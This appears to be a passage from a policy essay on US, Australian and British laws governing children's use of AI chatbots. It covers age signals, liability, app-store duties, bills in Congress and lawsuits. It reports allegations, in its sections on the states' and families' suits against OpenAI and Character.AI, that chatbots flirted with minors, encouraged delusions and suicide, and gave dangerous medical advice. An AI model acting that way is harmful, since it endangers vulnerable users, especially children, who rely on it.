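| 18 or over | Her mother's linked account gives her age as 14 | The company must go by what the mother entered |
| 18 or over | The company's classifier estimates that she is a minor | Unclear, but the company can choose to protect her |
| 18 or over | She writes that she is 13 | Unclear, but ignoring it is risky |
| 13 to 15 | The account's owner has proved that he is 19 | Unclear, because the evidence may describe two people |

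In American courts, "clear and convincing" usually means highly probable rather than just likely. If only about two-thirds of the people in a teenage version are minors, as in the earlier example, being placed in it would be weak evidence against the phone's signal. A very high score for one user might meet the standard.

A company can be more careful than the standard requires. It can give the girl the teenage version on weaker evidence, because nothing in the Act requires it to offer romantic role-play to everyone whose phone sends "18 or over". But it can't ask her to correct the age on her phone, because the Act forbids companies from prompting users to change their age information, presumably so that they don't coach children to claim to be older.

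A user's statement that she is 13 could become important in deciding whether the company had information about her age. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, ChatGPT sometimes repeated that age correctly while the account stayed in the adult version. A company whose product has just repeated a user's age would struggle to argue that it lacked that information. It could reply that people joke and write fiction, and that one remark isn't clear and convincing.

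The rule also gives companies a reason not to look for evidence beyond the signal. California forbids them from wilfully disregarding evidence they have, but doesn't require them to search for more once they have a signal. A company that analyses conversations may find information that overrides the signal and then have to act on it, which is less likely for a competitor that collects only the signal.

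### What good faith excuses

Suppose a mother enters the wrong birth year on her daughter's phone, the operating system passes "18 or over" to the chatbot company, and the company relies on it. The girl then has months of romantic conversations with the chatbot.

The 2025 version of California's Act protected operating-system providers and app stores from liability for a wrong signal if they had made a good-faith effort to comply. The 2026 amendments extended this protection to chatbot companies and other developers. Because the Act also imposes no penalty on parents, it may leave no one liable when a signal is wrong.

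The change is defensible because the law requires developers to request this signal and give it priority, so it would be harsh to punish them when the signal is wrong. But protecting them from liability also weakens their incentive to notice mistakes, especially ones they could easily have caught.

The defence has limits. A company that ignores the mother's correct entry in a linked account has broken the rule about conflicting evidence, so it would struggle to claim good faith. The clause also covers only wrong signals, so it doesn't protect a company whose chatbot flirts with the girl after the phone correctly sends "13 to 15".

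It is less clear whether the defence extends to claims under Adam's Law, which has no good-faith clause of its own, and a court will probably have to decide. A company could argue that it followed the law exactly when it determined the girl's age. Her lawyers could answer that the law defines a child by her real age and preserves duties under other laws.

The Act's exemption for shared devices leaves another gap. If the girl uses her 19-year-old friend's phone, the signal is accurate for him but not for her, and the Act holds nobody responsible for the mismatch.

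New York's law leads to a similar result, except that the company must first do a real check. A company that uses an approved method and gets the wrong answer appears to meet both of the law's conditions, since it has checked and doesn't know that the user is a minor. It must also delete the information it collected for the check immediately, which is good for privacy but could leave little evidence of whether it did the check properly.

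### Who can sue

Most of these laws leave enforcement to public officials:

| Law | Who can sue | What they can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| California's Digital Age Assurance Act | State attorney general | Up to $2,500 per affected child for negligence, or $7,500 if intentional |
| Adam's Law, public claims | Attorney general and certain other public prosecutors | Up to $5,000 per affected child for negligence, or $15,000 if intentional |
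| Adam's Law, private claims | A harmed child, or a parent on the child's behalf | Compensation for actual harm, legal costs and court orders |
| New York's chatbot law | State attorney general | Up to $25,000 per violation, plus damages and deletion of data or algorithms |

If a company negligently failed to protect 10,000 Californian children, the maximum penalty would be $25 million under the first law and $50 million under Adam's Law. New York's maximum is harder to predict because the law doesn't specify whether violations are counted per child, per conversation or per reply. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, adds that penalties in New York could include shutting down a chatbot.

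Under Adam's Law, families can sue a company that breaks the rules on crisis response, default settings or harmful replies, which apply only to companies that allow children. They can't use it to sue over a failure to check ages. If the girl gets into an adults-only companion app because its age check is careless, a prosecutor can sue over the check, but her family can't claim compensation under this law and would have to rely on older law, such as negligence or product liability.

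Families who can sue must also prove harm, and emotional harm counts only if the distress was serious, which would exclude a girl who was upset for an evening. If the company knows that a child has died or seriously harmed herself because of the conversations, it must keep the relevant records for at least three years. These records could matter as much as the penalties, because parents often have no other way to learn what the chatbot wrote.

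New York's law also voids any clause in a company's terms of use that waives liability for a violation or shifts it to users in exchange for access. A company therefore can't avoid the law by making every user promise that they are at least 18.

### When the app store has the duty

Texas requires app stores to check ages and obtain a parent's consent, but the stores don't write the chatbots' replies. If a mother approves a chatbot and it later encourages her daughter to hide her distress, the store has still met these requirements. The mother's approval might help the chatbot company argue that the family accepted the risk.

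A federal district court ruled in December 2025 that the Texas law was unconstitutional. An appeals court suspended that ruling in June 2026, and on 6 July the Supreme Court declined to step in. ABC News' *Supreme Court won't block state from enforcing age verification law* (2026) reports that Justice Samuel Alito's two orders were one sentence each. Texas can therefore enforce the law while the case continues, but the Supreme Court hasn't decided whether the law is constitutional.

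The challengers, a technology trade association and a student group, argue that the law restricts access to protected speech, including news and educational material, and overrides parents who want to supervise their children in their own way. Texas replies that without the law, a child with a phone could download almost anything and agree to the sale of her data without her parents knowing. Both arguments apply to chatbots. A store's check blocks a chatbot's help with algebra along with its romantic conversations, but without the check a parent may never learn that the app is on the phone.

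### Bills in Congress

The GUARD Act, the most ambitious federal bill on chatbots, would ban AI companions for minors. It passed committee unanimously on 30 April 2026 and would impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicit them to harm themselves (Senator Hawley's office, *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026).

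The U.S. Senate's revised *GUARD Act* (2025) would let a chatbot company use age information from a phone's operating system, but only if it came from a verified form of identification. A birthdate typed in by a parent wouldn't count. To satisfy the bill, California's system would have to collect stronger evidence, and many more people would have to show an ID to Apple or Google.

Under the bill as introduced in 2025, hiring an outside age checker also didn't relieve a chatbot company of its obligations or liability. This clause differed from California's good-faith defence because it would have kept the company responsible for its supplier's work. The committee later replaced the bill's whole text.

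Other bills are further along, but the House and Senate disagree on them. In June, the House passed a package on children's online safety by 267 votes to 117 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). The package leaves out a "duty of care", a general legal duty to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. Senators consider that duty essential. It would let a regulator or court examine a product's design even if the company had followed every specific rule.

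Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) identified a competing Senate bill as an obstacle to the House package. A Senate committee unanimously approved that bill, the Kids Online Safety Act, on 5 August (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). According to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*, it was one of four proposals the committee advanced that day, some of them about chatbots. Law360 also reports that several senators have called the House package "toothless".

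Two more bipartisan bills concern chatbots directly and would put the main duties on the provider. Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) describes the SAFE KIDS Act, which would set federal rules on child safety, privacy and parental controls for chatbot providers. News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) covers a bill that would require parental safeguards and prohibit romantic interactions with children. Meanwhile, Levy reports that President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI.

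### Australia and Britain

Australia spreads the duties across AI services, app stores and device makers. In September 2025 its regulator, eSafety, registered industry codes that took effect the following March. AI companion services must keep minors out of conversations that are sexual or that encourage suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, and separate codes cover app stores and device makers. A company that breaks a code can face a penalty of up to A$49.5 million. One company's failure therefore doesn't excuse the others, though a regulator may still have to work out which company failed.

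In Britain, the service is mainly responsible, but the Online Safety Act doesn't cover every chatbot. According to Ofcom, the Act applies if users can share a chatbot's output with each other, if the chatbot searches several websites, or if it can generate pornography. A companion that does none of these can fall outside the Act, even if a child becomes dependent on it. In February 2026, the government promised to bring all chatbots under the Act's duties on illegal content, but that change alone would do little about emotional dependence, which isn't illegal content.

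### Who wants the duty to fall elsewhere

Companies tend to prefer controls that somebody else has to run:

| Who | Where they want the age check | Their interest |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | App stores | Apple and Google would bear more of the cost and blame |
| Apple and Google | Apps, rather than a check on everyone at the store | They would avoid policing millions of apps and users |
| Large pornography sites | Devices | They would stop losing visitors to sites that don't check |
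| Age-check vendors | Individual services | Services are their customers, and a free signal from the phone could replace them |

Despite these interests, Meta is right that parents would find one approval system easier than dozens, and Apple is right that a store can't control what happens inside an app. But each company stresses the problem that others would have to solve under its preferred solution. An app store check also wouldn't change how Meta's own chatbot replies.

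Google's position is more complicated because it runs an app store, an operating system and a chatbot. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies are trying to shape state rules to exempt some of their key products. A narrow definition of "companion chatbot" could benefit a company more than a favourable rule about signals, because the rules would not apply at all to products outside the definition.

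### The case for holding developers responsible

In July 2026, Winecoff and Cooper of the Knight-Georgetown Institute made the fullest case for keeping responsibility with app developers, including chatbot companies. They argue that developers design the features that harm young people and that only developers can change them. If the law puts the main duty on app stores, they say, developers can leave those features as they are and treat the store's check as sufficient.

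In one analogy, an AI developer is like a restaurant, which depends on farmers and distributors but still has to serve safe food. The restaurant manages the risk through its choice of suppliers, contracts, audits and insurance. A chatbot company could manage age checks the same way. It might use an age signal from the phone, hire an outside company or build its own classifier, but it would still be responsible for the result.

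Developers would be free to choose their source of age information, because a law that prescribes one could lock in today's technology. If every company had to rely on the phone, none would have much reason to pay for a more accurate or private method. California comes close to requiring this by making the phone's signal the main indicator of age, and it in effect excuses developers when that signal is wrong.

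Winecoff and Cooper would require much less of operating systems. Mobile phone operating systems, but not those on computers, would have to supply an age signal on request to apps with a legal duty to act on it. Where practical, they would have to use cryptography that reveals only the age bracket.

App stores would have no duty to send signals, because every app uses the operating system but some reach users without a store. A signal from the store could also contradict the one from the operating system. A New York bill, S8102A, would give device manufacturers, operating systems and app stores the same duties, although a phone's hardware, operating system and app store may come from three different companies.

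A law that requires app stores to check ages when someone sets up a phone would also strengthen Apple and Google, which control most app distribution, because a rival store that the user installs a week later can't comply. This would work against regulators in Europe and Japan, who are trying to open app distribution to rivals.

Winecoff and Cooper recognise that small developers may struggle to check ages, and that more checks mean more privacy risk. They propose limiting the duty to services that have many users or pose the greatest risks to young people.

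### The case for policing a few device makers

The best argument against this is that Apple and Google would be easier to regulate than many separate app developers. Both have known addresses and large legal departments. Their stores together list nearly 4 million apps, though many appear in both. If just one in 1,000 of the 1.8 million apps in Google's store offered a companion chatbot, a regulator would have about 1,800 to watch. Some of their developers would have no office in the country and no money to pay a fine.

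The restaurant comparison is weakest on enforcement. An inspector can visit a restaurant and close it, but a regulator may have no way to act against a companion app run by three people abroad except through the app stores. If Apple and Google removed the app, most iPhone users and many Android users could no longer install it, even if the developer refused to cooperate.

Winecoff and Cooper reply that this convenience depends on today's concentrated market, and that safety rules shouldn't rely on it lasting. That is a good reason not to write Apple and Google into the law permanently. The argument is weaker for the next few years, when the market will probably stay concentrated and small companion apps may carry some of the highest risks. Even with the limit Winecoff and Cooper propose, the duty would cover those apps, but that wouldn't guarantee that anyone could punish their developers.

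The case for using app stores as a chokepoint is stronger for removing bad apps than for checking ages. A store can delete an app after a regulator finds that it breaks the law, without learning any user's age. But the store can't tell when a permitted chatbot has started flirting with a 14-year-old, and it has no power over the chatbot's website.

### What the states want from OpenAI

Courts can apply existing laws without waiting for the new ones. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer-protection laws much older than chatbots. According to Levy, the states accuse the company of hurting children and deceiving adults. Florida had already sued OpenAI in June.

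According to Tech Policy Press's summary of the complaints, the states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. They say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and either helped with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI says it has built industry-leading protections for young people and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry. The courts haven't decided whether the allegations are true.

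The states are asking judges to compare what OpenAI told the public with what its product did, which makes the location of the age check less important. If a company promises that its chatbot is safe for teenagers, it can't answer a claim about that promise by pointing to a wrong age signal from a phone. For example, OpenAI has said that ChatGPT defaults to the safer version when it isn't sure of a user's age. A court could check that statement against company records that outside testers can't see.

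These suits can also cover adults, whom most of the new laws leave out. An age signal would not help a 45-year-old who became delusional after weeks of conversation, but a state could argue that OpenAI misled him about the risks.

OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits, in which families usually have to prove that the chatbot helped cause the harm. In one, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025, allege that ChatGPT encouraged him. OpenAI has argued that he misused the product and broke its terms, which required a parent's consent for users under 18. The dispute is partly about whether OpenAI can shift responsibility to a child through a consent requirement it didn't verify.

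In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, and declined at that stage to hold that its replies were protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective. If higher courts treat chatbot replies as protected speech, states will find it harder to regulate their content and may turn back to controls on who can use chatbots.
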